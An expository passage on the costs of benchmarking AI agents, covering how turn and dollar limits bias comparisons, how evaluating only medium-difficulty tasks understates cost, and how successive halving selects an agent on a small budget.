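Stopping limits can bias a comparison even when costs are recorded correctly. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* first stopped runs after 60 turns, which cut off 112 of them. Runs with short task descriptions were more likely to reach the limit because they needed more turns. With a limit of 120 turns, 108 of the 112 runs finished successfully. Keeping the first limit would have counted all 112 as failures and made the short descriptions look less reliable than they were.

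A report should state every limit on steps, tokens, time and money, and how many runs reached each one. The effect of a dollar limit changes with token prices. After Luna's price cut, a $5 cap allowed five times as many tokens as before, so an agent that used to reach the cap might now succeed. Multiplying old token counts by new prices can't account for that possible change in success rate.

### Choosing tasks and agents on a small budget

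All these remedies require more runs, which are expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. One way to save money is to use only tasks of medium difficulty, because tasks that nearly all agents solve, or nearly all fail, do little to distinguish one agent from another.

Srinivasan and Menzies found that evaluating agents only on tasks with mid-range pass rates can distort the cost. On the SWE-bench set, tasks with pass rates below 30% cost $4.38 per attempt, while those from 30% to 70% cost $2.59. An evaluation limited to the second group understated the cost of the full benchmark by 20.4%. That result assumes the researchers already know each task's pass rate. A more realistic version, which first estimated the pass rates from a random sample, understated the cost by only 2.7%.

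The bias in cost per success can be larger, because the omitted tasks cost more and the agent is less likely to solve them. With hypothetical success rates of 15% on the hard tasks and 50% on the medium-difficulty ones, the cost per success would be about $9.50 across both groups but $5.20 on the medium-difficulty tasks alone.

The remedy is to estimate cost from a separate random sample of tasks. This brought the estimate for the SWE-bench set within 1% of the true cost, but the estimate for SciCode was still 15% too low.

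Srinivasan and Menzies also tested ways of choosing an agent without running every agent on every task. One of the best was successive halving, which spends the same small amount on each agent, drops the less accurate half, and repeats with the rest. In simulations based on the SWE-bench logs, it reached their target for $354, compared with $5,400 for running everything.

The target was lenient because it required only that 80% of the simulated choices be affordable agents that the test couldn't distinguish from the best affordable one. On SciCode, where the test couldn't distinguish any of the agents from one another, every affordable choice counted as a success. On the SWE-bench set, successive halving with a quarter of the full budget picked the best affordable agent 60.5% of the time, though its choices were only 1.4 points less accurate on average.

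The main simulations also assumed that the evaluator knew the cost of each run before paying for it. Without that knowledge, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks. When the budget was a tenth of the full cost of the SWE-bench set, every simulation overspent, but by only $3.04 on average.
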